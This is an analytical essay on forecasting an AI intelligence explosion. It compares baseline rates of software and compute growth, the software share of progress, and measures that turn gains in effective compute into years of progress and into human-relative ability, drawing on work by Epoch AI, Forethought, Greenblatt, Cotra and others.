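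Anson Ho worked on both the 3x and the 6x estimates. His current best guess, given in the Epoch AI essay, is that software improves about 10x a year once post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the baseline would be 45x a year, higher than any in the table. The ends of his interval would give 9x and 225x.

Ho also explains why 10x a year could seem too high. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so that rate implies that software became about a million times as efficient between them. Their designs don't look different enough to explain that gain, and Ho thinks much of it may have come from better training data. He also cites an example that suggests slower software growth, of 2x to 5x a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used the same amount of training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on a test of general knowledge.

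### Why the estimates disagree

Some estimates leave out large parts of software progress. The 3x figure, for example, excludes the training that produced reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models brought a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests, so this omission alone could remove an OOM. Outsiders can't calculate a trend because companies publish too little about the compute they use after the main training run.

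Estimates based on matching an older model can also be too high, because later developers can learn from the model they are trying to match. In distillation, for example, they train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the capability of the model it copied and took only 3% as much compute to train. The usual calculation counts the small model's training compute but not the large one's. An intelligence explosion has to go beyond the best existing models, where developers have no better model to copy. A forecaster who used the catch-up rate as a baseline would probably overestimate how much effective compute a year is worth, and so underestimate how many years of progress the explosion would represent.

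Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that every developer had equally good software at any given date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have biased their estimate of the growth rate in either direction, and that the true rate might be as little as a ninth of it. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

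Finally, the gain from an improvement can depend on the size of the training run, as it did in the comparison of transformers with LSTMs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used experiments of this kind to estimate software growth of 2.23x a year for runs of about 10^23 operations. The largest experiments used only about 10^18 operations, so the estimate extrapolates across five OOMs, and it omits post-training. Epoch AI considers it hard to compare directly with the other estimates, nearly all of which assume that a software improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

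### Converting orders of magnitude into years

Dividing a gain in OOMs by the logarithm of each baseline gives the following numbers of years:

| Baseline rate | 3 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 10 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 3.0 years | 6.0 years | 10.0 years |
| 15x a year | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 8.5 years |
| 28x a year | 2.1 years | 4.1 years | 6.9 years |
| 35x a year | 1.9 years | 3.9 years | 6.5 years |
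| 45x a year | 1.8 years | 3.6 years | 6.0 years |

Large differences between baseline growth rates produce smaller differences in years because the conversion uses logarithms. A baseline of 28x per year is nearly three times a baseline of 10x, but it reduces the number of years by only about a third. With compute growing 4.5x per year, Ho's 80% interval for software progress would make six orders of magnitude of effective compute equivalent to between 2.6 and 6.3 years.

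The choice of baseline also affects how far apart two forecasters appear to be. Ho gives about a 15% chance that automating AI research would produce five OOMs of software progress in a year. That would be five years of AI progress at Forethought's baseline, but three at the 45x implied by Ho's own estimate of software growth. Forethought gives about a 60% chance of three years, so Ho is much more sceptical if both use his baseline. The gap is smaller at Forethought's baseline, because Forethought's chance of five years must lie between its 60% for three years and its 20% for ten, which is still above Ho's 15%.

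### When the baseline cancels out

The choice of baseline makes no difference to a forecast that starts from a speed-up. Suppose software improves m times as fast as before, and software supplied a fraction s of recent progress. If the baseline rate is b, one calendar year brings m × s × log₁₀(b) OOMs. Converting this to years means dividing by log₁₀(b) again:

years of progress = m × s × log₁₀(b) ÷ log₁₀(b) = m × s

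With a speed-up of 8 and a software share of one half, the result is four years of AI progress at any baseline growth rate. The gain in effective compute rises with the baseline, from 4.0 OOMs at 10x a year to 4.7 at 15x and 5.8 at 28x. The number of years still depends on the software share, so the forecaster has to estimate it.

Greenblatt's median forecast for the first year after AI fully automates AI research is a gain of 6 OOMs, or about five years of progress at 15x a year. In Redwood Research's essay, he explains that people often begin such estimates by asking how much faster research would go than it did with human researchers. If his figure came entirely from a speed-up, changing the baseline to 28x a year would leave the forecast at about five years but raise the gain from 6 OOMs to more than 7. The number of years would then be more reliable than the number of OOMs.

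The baseline doesn't cancel when a forecast starts from a fixed number of OOMs, such as the distance to the limit of software progress. A higher baseline brings Forethought's limit, which is 6 to 16 OOMs away, closer in years:

| Baseline rate | Distance to the limit | Chance that the limit is more than ten years away |
|---|---|---|
| 10x a year | 6 to 16 years | 60% |
| 15x a year | 5.1 to 13.6 years | 42% |
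| 28x a year | 4.1 to 11.1 years | 15% |
| 35x a year | 3.9 to 10.4 years | 6% |

In Forethought's simulation, which counts a 10x increase in effective compute as one year of progress, 18% of runs achieved ten years of progress within one year. If a year were worth 28x instead, that share could be at most about 15%, because the other runs would not have enough room for ten years of progress at all. Three years would remain possible in every run, although progress would slow down sooner. The ten-year forecast therefore depends much more on the choice of 10x than the three-year forecast does.

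The comparison is fair only if the limit and the baseline include the same kinds of improvement. Anthropic's 35x includes post-training enhancements, so dividing an estimate of the limit that excludes them by Anthropic's rate gives too few years. A forecaster who uses a higher baseline because it covers more kinds of software progress should also ask how much further those kinds of progress could go.

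The growth rate of software can affect the forecast even when the baseline cancels out of the conversion, because several estimates of r, the returns to software R&D, assume that software improved 3x a year. If the true rate was 10x and the estimate of research effort stayed the same, r would roughly double, which would make accelerating progress much more likely.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds that the rate of efficiency progress strongly affects whether an explosion happens. In his model, an explosion requires AI both to become able to do more research tasks and to do them with less compute. An explosion occurred in 49% of his simulated cases overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the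 uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while knowing all the other inputs would remove 24%.

### Baselines tied to fixed dates

"Recent progress" covers a different period every year, so some definitions name the dates. Anthropic did this in October 2024 in its threshold for AI systems that might need stronger safeguards. A model would reach the threshold if it could either fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically accelerate the growth of effective compute. The second condition required the effective training compute of the world's most capable model to grow, or be projected to grow, as much in one year as it had in two average years between early 2018 and early 2024.

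Growth of 35x a year compounds to 1,225x over two years, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000x. In March 2025, Anthropic split the two conditions into separate thresholds and kept the same figures for the second.

Forethought would count a thousandfold gain in effective compute as three years of progress, while Anthropic counted it as two. If effective compute had really grown 10x a year from 2018 to 2024, two years of progress would have been a hundredfold gain, and the threshold's figure of 1,000x would have been ten times higher than its wording implied.

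Defining a year of progress by fixed dates keeps the unit the same over time, but progress between those dates may have been slower than it is now. Ho, Denain and colleagues looked for a change of pace in their capability scores, and their best fit had scores rising 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. If that is right, each year since then has brought almost two years of progress at the earlier rate, even before any intelligence explosion. But the evidence is weak. The increase fell just short of the twofold change the researchers required, and their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average in tests on artificial data that had none.

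METR and the Forecasting Research Institute also used 2018 to 2024 in their pilot survey, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. They asked how likely it was that, within some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. That growth would average at least three years of progress per year. Their informal description of the same pace used the three years up to GPT-5 instead. The two versions match only if AI progressed equally fast in both periods.

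The survey's definition of effective compute allows an imaginary team about three months to adapt old algorithms, because a design from 2018 might work badly with vastly more compute unless someone adjusted it. To determine when two very different models perform equally well, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute specified a hypothetical panel of experts who would use tests and other investigations to judge the models' relative economic value.

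The question compares one period with another, so forecasters could answer it without choosing a baseline rate. But they may have imagined very different amounts of progress. Six years of progress is 6 OOMs of effective compute at 10x a year and 9.3 OOMs at 35x a year, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

The eight experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave 8%. Both groups thought that growth in physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much and that post-training enhancements were the most likely source of faster progress.

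The survey then asked how participants would change their forecasts if AI reached certain levels of ability. If AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the experts' median would barely move, to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' would rise to 18%. Better-than-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would make little difference to either group's forecast, partly because many participants already expected AI to reach such scores by 2027.

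The groups disagreed more about a case in which a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers. In that case, the survey's experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. This case is the closest to Forethought's scenario, and the experts' answer is broadly in line with Forethought's 60%. But the survey's question differed from Forethought's by requiring the faster pace to last two years and allowing compute to keep growing.

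The participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but a wide gap remained between them. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had matched humans across most kinds of work, while the superforecasters were divided.

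METR treats the results as only suggestive because the groups were small and some individual answers differed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seem to have understood the acceleration differently from how the organisers intended, judging by their written explanations.

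## How does the split between hardware and software change the count?

The software share is the fraction of recent progress, measured in orders of magnitude, that came from software. The larger the share, the more a given speedup in software research adds to overall progress. If software improves eight times as fast while compute stays fixed, each calendar year brings 2.4 years of overall progress at a software share of 30%, and 4.4 years at 55%. Published estimates of the share vary at least that much, and some researchers doubt that anyone can cleanly separate software's contribution from compute's.

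### Frozen and growing compute

Suppose that in a baseline year compute grows by a factor c and software efficiency by a factor a. Effective compute then grows by c × a, which in OOMs is log₁₀(c) + log₁₀(a). The software share s is the part of this sum that comes from software:

s = log₁₀(a) ÷ (log₁₀(c) + log₁₀(a))

If software now improves m times as fast while compute stays frozen, the baseline cancels out, as before, and the number of years of overall progress per calendar year is:

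overall pace with frozen compute = s × m

If compute keeps growing at its old rate, it still contributes what it did before, which is a fraction 1 − s of a baseline year:

overall pace with growing compute = (1 − s) + s × m

For an eightfold software speed-up, the formulas give these results:

| Software share | Pace with frozen compute | Pace with growing compute | Speed-up needed to keep the old pace with frozen compute |
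|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| 0.42 | 3.4 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.55 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

The last column shows the effect of freezing compute. If software's share is 0.3, software has to improve more than three times as fast just to make up for the lost hardware growth.

Growing compute adds less than one year of progress per calendar year, however fast software improves, so it matters a lot when the software speed-up is small but very little when it is large. If hardware and software each account for half of progress, a twofold software speed-up gives 1.0 years of progress per calendar year with frozen compute and 1.5 with growing compute, while a 32-fold speed-up gives 16 and 16.5. But the formula covers only the direct contribution of compute. More chips would also let researchers run more and larger experiments, which would increase the software speed-up.

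Software's share of AI progress, s, also affects the chance of reaching a given number of years. If compute is frozen and the pace is constant, making three years of overall progress in one year requires a software speed-up of 3 ÷ s, which is 6 at a share of 0.5 and 10 at a share of 0.3. About 60% of draws from Forethought's range for the initial speed-up exceed 6, but only 42% exceed 10.

Software's share of AI progress cancels out when people estimate the overall speed-up directly. Forethought's surveyed researchers gave an average of 5x, which Forethought converted to 10x for software using a share of 0.5. A share of 0.42 would have given about 12x for software, and multiplying that by 0.42 would have returned the same five years of progress per year. The share does affect the count when the evidence is about software alone, such as the 15x from Forethought's economic model.

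### Estimates of the share

Forecasters can calculate software's share of total growth from the growth rates of compute and software. If compute grows 4.5x a year (0.65 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) and software grows 3x (0.48 OOMs), software supplies 42% of the total. If software instead grows 6.3x a year (0.80 OOMs), its share is 55%. Anthropic's figures from 2024, 4.2x for compute and 8.4x for software, imply a share of 60%.

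Anson Ho's best guess of 10x for software also gives software about a 60% share of progress when compute grows 4.5x. The ends of his 80% interval, 2x and 50x, give shares of 32% and 72%. An eightfold speed-up in software progress with frozen compute would then produce between 2.5 and 5.8 years of overall progress per year.

Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, which is hard to reconcile with its baseline of 10x a year. An equal split of 10x means that compute and software each grew 3.2x, yet most estimates put the growth of training compute at 4x to 5x. If compute grew 4.5x and the total was 10x, software grew only 2.2x and its share was 35%. The median speed-up of 8 would then produce 2.8 years of overall progress per year instead of four. Forethought could instead keep the equal split and raise the baseline to 20x, which would leave the four years unchanged.

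Software's share of progress was smaller in older research. In a 2024 study of language models, Ho and colleagues attributed slightly under two thirds of the growth in effective compute since 2014 to physical compute. Their rounded growth factors, 22,000 for algorithms and a million for compute, give software a 42% share on a log scale.

Ho and colleagues also used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit among causes by adding them in every order and averaging the difference each one makes. This method attributed 60% to 95% of performance gains to compute scaling and only 5% to 40% to algorithms. For example, the share attributed to algorithms was 24% between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, and 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They think the most likely reason for the decline is that spending on compute rose sharply, since they saw no clear slowdown in algorithmic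 progress after 2018.

These percentages can't go directly into the formulas because they are shares of the fall in prediction error, while s is a share of OOMs. The same number of OOMs can reduce error by different amounts at different stages. Including post-training would also increase software's contribution, perhaps considerably for models released since 2023.

### Aschenbrenner's decade

If software accounts for half of AI progress, anyone who mistakes a forecast of software progress for one of overall progress will overestimate the predicted progress by a factor of two. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known forecast of software progress in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AI systems doing the research would probably need less than a year to make "a human-decade of algorithmic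 progress", which he put at five or more orders of magnitude.

His rates come from the preceding chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, where he estimates that compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Ten years of algorithmic progress is therefore five OOMs, which equals five years of overall progress because compute and algorithms together add one OOM a year. The formulas give the same result for frozen compute, where a tenfold speed-up at a share of one half gives a pace of 5. With growing compute, the pace is 5.5.

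Aschenbrenner sometimes drops the qualifier "algorithmic". Elsewhere in the chapter he writes of "compressing a decade of advances into a year", and his timeline for 2028 or 2029 has a "10x+ pace of progress". Someone who saw only those phrases might expect ten years of overall progress, which at 10x a year would be ten OOMs. That is 100,000 times the gain from the five OOMs he calculated.

He also compares the gain to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years. By his estimates, GPT-4's training used 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-2's, and algorithms added one or two OOMs, for a total of about 4.5 to 6 OOMs. That is more than one OOM a year because compute rose unusually fast between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

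The conversion also depends on what counts as software. Aschenbrenner separates algorithmic efficiency from "unhobbling", which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, step-by-step reasoning, tools and scaffolding. Forethought counts all of these as software. If unhobbling added another 0.5 OOMs a year, close to Anthropic's informal estimate for post-training, a baseline year would be worth 1.5 OOMs, and software would account for two thirds of that. Five OOMs would then equal 3.3 years of overall progress, while speeding up all software progress tenfold, including unhobbling, would bring 6.7 years.

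The wording also affects comparisons between forecasts. Forethought's three and ten years of AI progress equal six and twenty years of software progress, so Aschenbrenner's decade of software progress lies between them, even though it sounds more than three times as large as Forethought's "three years".

### Software gains that depend on scale

The formulas treat software and compute as separate factors. This works if a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, large or small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by trying to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from.

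They began with a small transformer and changed one component at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters or the way the network represents word order. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same prediction error. Most of the changes improved efficiency less than twofold. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from an LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test, such as better data, brought the total to about 76, which left a 290-fold gap.

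Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers ranging from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. By contrast, a modern transformer's advantage over a version without the main improvements made since 2017 stayed about the same at every size.

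A correction to training practice in 2022 also helped large models most. Researchers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and the "Chinchilla" scaling laws showed that model size and data should grow in proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of this change mathematically and extrapolated their other results to the training budgets of 2023:

| Source of the gain | Gain at 2023 budgets | OOMs |
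|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7x | 0.6 |
| Improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6x | 0.4 |
| Total | 3,360x | 3.5 |

The total is about 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 2.8x for Ho and colleagues, leaving a 6.5-fold gap between the two studies. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88% of the orders of magnitude.

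Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at 2017 compute budgets. Much of the gain therefore came with the invention itself, and growing compute then added to it. It would be wrong to conclude that growing compute caused 88% of software progress.

The measured rate of software progress depends on which old algorithm a researcher compares new models with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of transformers trained with increasing amounts of compute. These models use "mixture of experts", a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs rises 63% a year, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at about 2x, so software isn't improving by the second comparison.

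If part of the measured software growth came from using old inventions at larger scale, that part would stop when compute stopped growing. Faster research wouldn't multiply it, because it didn't come from new research. If software appeared to improve 3x a year and scaling up old inventions accounted for 1.63x of that, new inventions contributed the remaining 1.84x. With compute growing 4.5x a year, the share of overall progress that faster research could multiply would fall from 42% to 23%. If research then sped up eightfold while compute stayed fixed, each year would bring 1.9 years of overall progress instead of 3.4.

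Holding compute fixed could also make inventions harder to find. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an algorithm that excels only in large training runs may look unremarkable in small tests. Forethought partly allowed for this when it lowered r, the returns to software R&D, but left the software share at one half.

One reply is that an explosion would begin with far more compute than anyone had in 2017, so a new invention comparable to the transformer could bring a very large gain immediately. Freezing compute would only stop that gain from growing. Gundlach and colleagues themselves also suggest that future progress may depend on finding such architectures, and ASARA might find them much faster than people do.

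The size of the effect is also uncertain. The experiments used tiny models, and the 352x figure depends on extending a trend across several orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and transformer trends by 25% up or down, the two scale-dependent changes still produced most of the gains they could explain, but the exact multiples could shift. Better-tuned LSTMs might also narrow the gap with transformers.

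Ho and colleagues had earlier tested statistical models in which the benefit of scaling changed over time. These fitted the data about as well as their main model, which assumes a constant rate of efficiency gains, so their data can't show which description is right. Neither study covers reinforcement learning or the training of reasoning models, which have become important sources of software progress.

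### What algorithmic progress consists of

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026) uses these experiments to argue that the eight-month halving time for training compute is mostly an artefact of the method. He imagines developers who switch to transformers in 2018 and then scale them up until 2025 without changing anything else. If the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold in that time, the method counts this as a tenfold improvement in algorithms, although nobody has improved them.

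Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds:

| Kind of progress | Byrnes's estimate of its size |
|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms | The transformer, plus probably less than 10x since 2018 |
| Methods that allow longer inputs | Probably very important, but hard to quantify |
| Optimisations for particular hardware and training set-ups | Perhaps 20x over a hasty first version, with a ceiling |
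| Better training data | Important, but no overall figure |
| Changes that efficiency doesn't capture, such as reasoning and tools | Important, but not measurable on this scale |

A gain of 10x since 2018 is about 30% a year. With compute growing 4.5x a year, software's share of progress would be 15%, and speeding up software progress eightfold with compute frozen would produce just 1.2 years of overall progress per year. The 15% share is too low for all software because it omits everything else in the table. But it shows how much the usual shares depend on data, reasoning and other improvements that researchers have found hard to measure.

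Byrnes also explains how developers could count the same progress as both hardware and software. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' theoretical capacity, then buys more chips, and the larger network runs at only 40%. Its engineers restore the figure to 60%. They might reasonably report a 1.5x gain from software, but a forecaster who also counts every new chip at the original 60% has already included that gain. This double-counting would make both the software share and the baseline too high.

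Byrnes suspects that double-counting helps explain an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4x a year. With compute growing 4.5x a year, Amodei's figure gives a software share of 48%. Byrnes notes that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about the subject. Amodei can also see his company's unpublished improvements, so his estimate may be closer to the truth even if some double-counting inflates it.

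As a rough check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy says it cost $73 to train, roughly 600 times less than the $43,000 or so spent on GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that better data could account for 8x of this fall, cheaper hardware for 6x, better learning algorithms for 5x and optimisations for 2.5x, but he didn't test this breakdown. If it is right, software improved about 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year. With compute growing 4.5x a year, software would account for about 30% of overall progress.

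Developers might struggle to keep producing better data in an explosion with frozen compute. A large model can write training material for a smaller one, but a developer that can't train a larger model can't use this method for its best model. Forethought acknowledges that developers might have to use significant compute to generate good data, which they didn't need to do in the past. However, ASARA could check, select and rewrite training material far more carefully than people can.

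### From a doubled pace back to research labour

The growing-compute formula also works in reverse. Given the overall pace of progress, we can estimate how much faster software is improving, and from that how much more research labour AI is supplying. Cotra did this in November 2026, using METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had become about twice as fast.

Cotra credits the acceleration to software. Since software is only one of the two factors in effective compute, its pace has to more than double for the overall pace to double. She puts the necessary speed-up at perhaps 2.5x to 3x. Setting the growing-compute formula equal to 2 gives m = 1 + 1/s, where m is the software speed-up and s is the software share, so her range corresponds to a share between one half and two thirds. A share of 0.42 would require a speed-up of 3.4x, and a share of 0.3 would require 4.3x. Cotra then uses a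 wider range of 2x to 3x to allow for uncertainty about the size of the acceleration and how much of it AI caused.

To get from software progress to labour, Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship, the same form Forethought uses, with labour and experimental compute about equally important. Software progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so a speed-up of 2x to 3x requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour.

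The squaring depends on two assumptions: the equal weights, and the Cobb-Douglas form itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) presents Cobb-Douglas as the middle case, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Changing the assumptions gives these requirements:

| Assumption | Labour needed for 2x software progress | Labour needed for 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra: equal weights, elasticity 1 | 4x | 9x |
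| Labour has a weight of 0.55, elasticity 1 | 3.5x | 7.4x |
| Labour has a weight of one third, elasticity 1 | 8x | 27x |
| Equal weights, elasticity 0.7 | 5.4x | 26x |

Ryan Greenblatt uses a weight of 0.55 in a model of AI research, and Ho and Whitfill's spending data suggest one third. The estimates differ much more for a threefold speed-up than for a twofold one, so uncertainty about the software share at the start of the calculation leads to greater uncertainty about labour.

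Cotra then adjusts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate. AI therefore has to multiply labour by a growing factor to sustain the doubled pace. She thinks the necessary factor may be about 10 after several months, though she considers substantially higher or lower values plausible. Anthropic's staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

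Cotra uses "tenfold labour" to mean researchers who do everything ten times as fast, which is more useful than ten times as many researchers. Under Forethought's median inputs, which allow for duplicated work, speeding up software progress 2x to 3x would take 10 to 39 times as many researchers working at normal speed.

The calculation also assumes that compute for experiments stayed on its earlier trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably didn't, because a company has a strong reason to buy more compute for its researchers when they become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, software progress goes twice as fast if labour and experimental compute both double. A speed-up of 2x to 3x would then need only 2 to 3 times as much of each, ignoring any increase needed because ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli estimates that including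 the extra compute reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration from METR's estimate of 80% to less than half.

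## What does a year of progress say about capability?

A figure in years of progress measures a rise in effective compute, so it doesn't directly show what the resulting AI could do. Most readers rely on examples for that, such as Forethought's two three-year steps, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and from ChatGPT to o3. ChatGPT could answer questions on most subjects, and o3 could solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. Three years of progress in one year would be another step of that size. Davidson and Houlden expect AI to match top human experts in all parts of AI research before that step begins, and to be significantly superhuman in many broad domains after it.

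The examples only show how much systems well below expert level improved in three years. Forethought applies them to expert-level AI by assuming that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving AI as much as before. Even if that is right, users might not notice an equal improvement in an AI that already knows more than they do. ChatGPT seemed like a huge leap partly because it turned a curiosity into a useful tool. But the same improvement could also have a larger effect in expert-level AI, because small differences at the top of a profession can matter more than large ones lower down.

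Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* turns the difference between GPT generations into a unit of capability called "1 GPT". Based on recent years, gaining 1 GPT takes a thousandfold increase in effective compute, or three years of progress at 10x a year. Aschenbrenner's estimate of 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude for the two steps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 roughly agrees. But the unit describes future systems by comparing them with past ones, so explaining what a gain of 1 GPT means above expert level requires some comparison with people.

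### What one order of magnitude buys

Ryan Greenblatt attempted that comparison in June 2025, in the Redwood Research essay where he forecasts a gain of 6 OOMs in the first year after full automation. He supposes that developers use each OOM to run 3x as many copies, make each copy think 1.25x as fast, and improve its rank among human professionals by 20x.

Moving from the 1,000th-best software engineer in the world to the 100th-best is a 10x improvement in rank. Greenblatt thinks a given gain in effective compute improves rank by about the same factor anywhere in the top quarter of a profession. To extend the scale beyond the best person on Earth, he imagines choosing from several Earths, so a further 10x improvement makes an AI as good as the best person on ten Earths.

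Developers could instead focus entirely on making AI smarter. Greenblatt expects them not to, because some work benefits more from having more workers than from having smarter ones. They would also need to shorten their training runs to fit several generations of models into a year, which favours smaller and faster models. He later estimated that focusing only on ability would increase the gain in ability only slightly, since many discoveries that make AI cheaper or faster can't be used to make it smarter.

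At the point of full automation, he guesses that a company could run the equivalent of 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed. The factor of 50 comes from working around the clock (3x), thinking faster (5x), coordinating better (2x) and switching between larger and smaller models (2x), which makes 60 before he rounds it down. Six OOMs then have the following effect:

| | At full automation | After 6 OOMs |
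|---|---|---|
| Parallel copies | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50x | 200x |
| Copies × speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Rank in AI research | 10th-best person | Best person on 10 million Earths |
| Rank in similar professions | 100th-best person | Best person on 1 million Earths |

Six successive 3x gains in the number of copies make a thousandfold increase, because Greenblatt treats 3x as half an order of magnitude (OOM). Six gains of 1.25x in speed make about 4x. Six 20x improvements in rank multiply to 64 million, which he rounds to 8 OOMs. In AI research, one of those 8 OOMs takes the AI from tenth place to first, and the other seven take it beyond the best person.

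Greenblatt thinks such systems would vastly outperform the rest of the world at intellectual work. Their total labour would be comparable to that of the whole human population, and each AI worker would be far better than the best human. Even without further progress in AI, he gives them about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as much as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing would. He says he is very uncertain and could easily change his mind.

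### Rank and standard deviations

Greenblatt prefers a different measure of ability, the standard deviation (SD), which describes how widely people in a profession vary. He estimates that an OOM adds about 1.2 SDs of ability, along with the same gains in copies and speed. If ability follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, then in a profession of 2 million people each SD corresponds to the following rank:

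| SDs above the median | Rank |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million |
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 2 | 50,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 |
| 4 | 63 |
| 5 | Best person on 2 Earths |
| 6 | Best person on 500 Earths |
| 7 | Best person on 400,000 Earths |

Each additional SD improves rank by a larger factor than the last, because the tail of a bell curve thins out faster the further out it goes. Starting from about 1.5 SDs above the median, a gain of 1.2 SDs improves rank by roughly 20x, so the two measures agree there. Near the top of the profession, the same gain improves rank by about 250x.

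After 6 OOMs, AI's position relative to humans depends heavily on which measure a forecaster extends. In research outside AI, the starting system is about 4 SDs above the median, or 1 SD below the best person. Adding 7.2 SDs brings it to about 11, roughly 6 SDs above the best person. Finding one human that able would take about 10^21 Earths if the bell curve continued that far. Under the rank measure, it would take only a million Earths, which corresponds to about 7 SDs above the median, or 2 above the best person.

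In Greenblatt's notation, the fraction of people who are better than the AI falls roughly as follows, where x is the gain in OOMs and a is a constant:

rank measure: 10^(−a × x)

SD measure: 10^(−(a × x)²)

He thinks the rank measure may be more accurate around the level of top humans, because AI has taken longer to pass through that range than the SD measure would predict. Above that level, he thinks the rank measure makes progress look too slow. In the board game Go, for example, he guesses that developers could now train a program with 3 to 8 OOMs more effective compute than AI needed to start beating the best human. He expects that program to easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

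At 20x per OOM, the rank measure would equate the program with the best player across 8,000 to 26 billion Earths. A billion falls inside that range, so the example counts strongly against the rank measure only if the lead is nearer 3 OOMs, or if no number of Earths would produce a worthy opponent. Greenblatt thinks there may be no such number, because the physical limits of the brain must cap human ability somewhere. He puts that cap at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median. An AI at 11 SDs would be beyond it, and comparing that AI with imaginary people would only be a way to extend the curve.

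### Where 1.2 standard deviations comes from

The evidence for the gain in ability comes from four comparisons:

| Comparison | SDs per OOM | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on human exams | About 1 | GPT-4 was close to the top score on at least one |
| o1-preview, o1 and o3 in programming and mathematics contests | About 1 | Counts only part of the training compute |
| Brain size and IQ in humans | 2 to 6 | Other factors may affect both |
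| Go program AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 | Compares stages of one training run |

Exam publishers report how human scores vary, so the gains between models can be compared directly with differences between people. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT and by 1.9 on an advanced calculus exam. Greenblatt summarises the improvement as about 1 SD and estimates that GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude more effective compute.

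For OpenAI's reasoning models, Greenblatt counts the compute used in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar jump from o1-preview to o1 plausible. A reader objected that total training compute, including the earlier training on text, probably grew much less than tenfold, so the gain per order of magnitude of compute could be well above 1 standard deviation. Greenblatt replied that his estimate was probably only slightly too low, because reinforcement learning drives most of the improvement on contest problems.

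Greenblatt compares model size with brain size. People whose brains are 1 SD larger score about 0.3 SDs higher on IQ tests. One SD is about 12% of brain volume, so a tenfold larger brain is 20 SDs larger, which suggests a gain of 6 SDs in IQ. If a tenfold larger model also needs ten times as much data, it takes two OOMs more training compute, so the gain is 3 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt trusts this evidence less than results from machine learning, but it raises his estimate above 1 SD per OOM.

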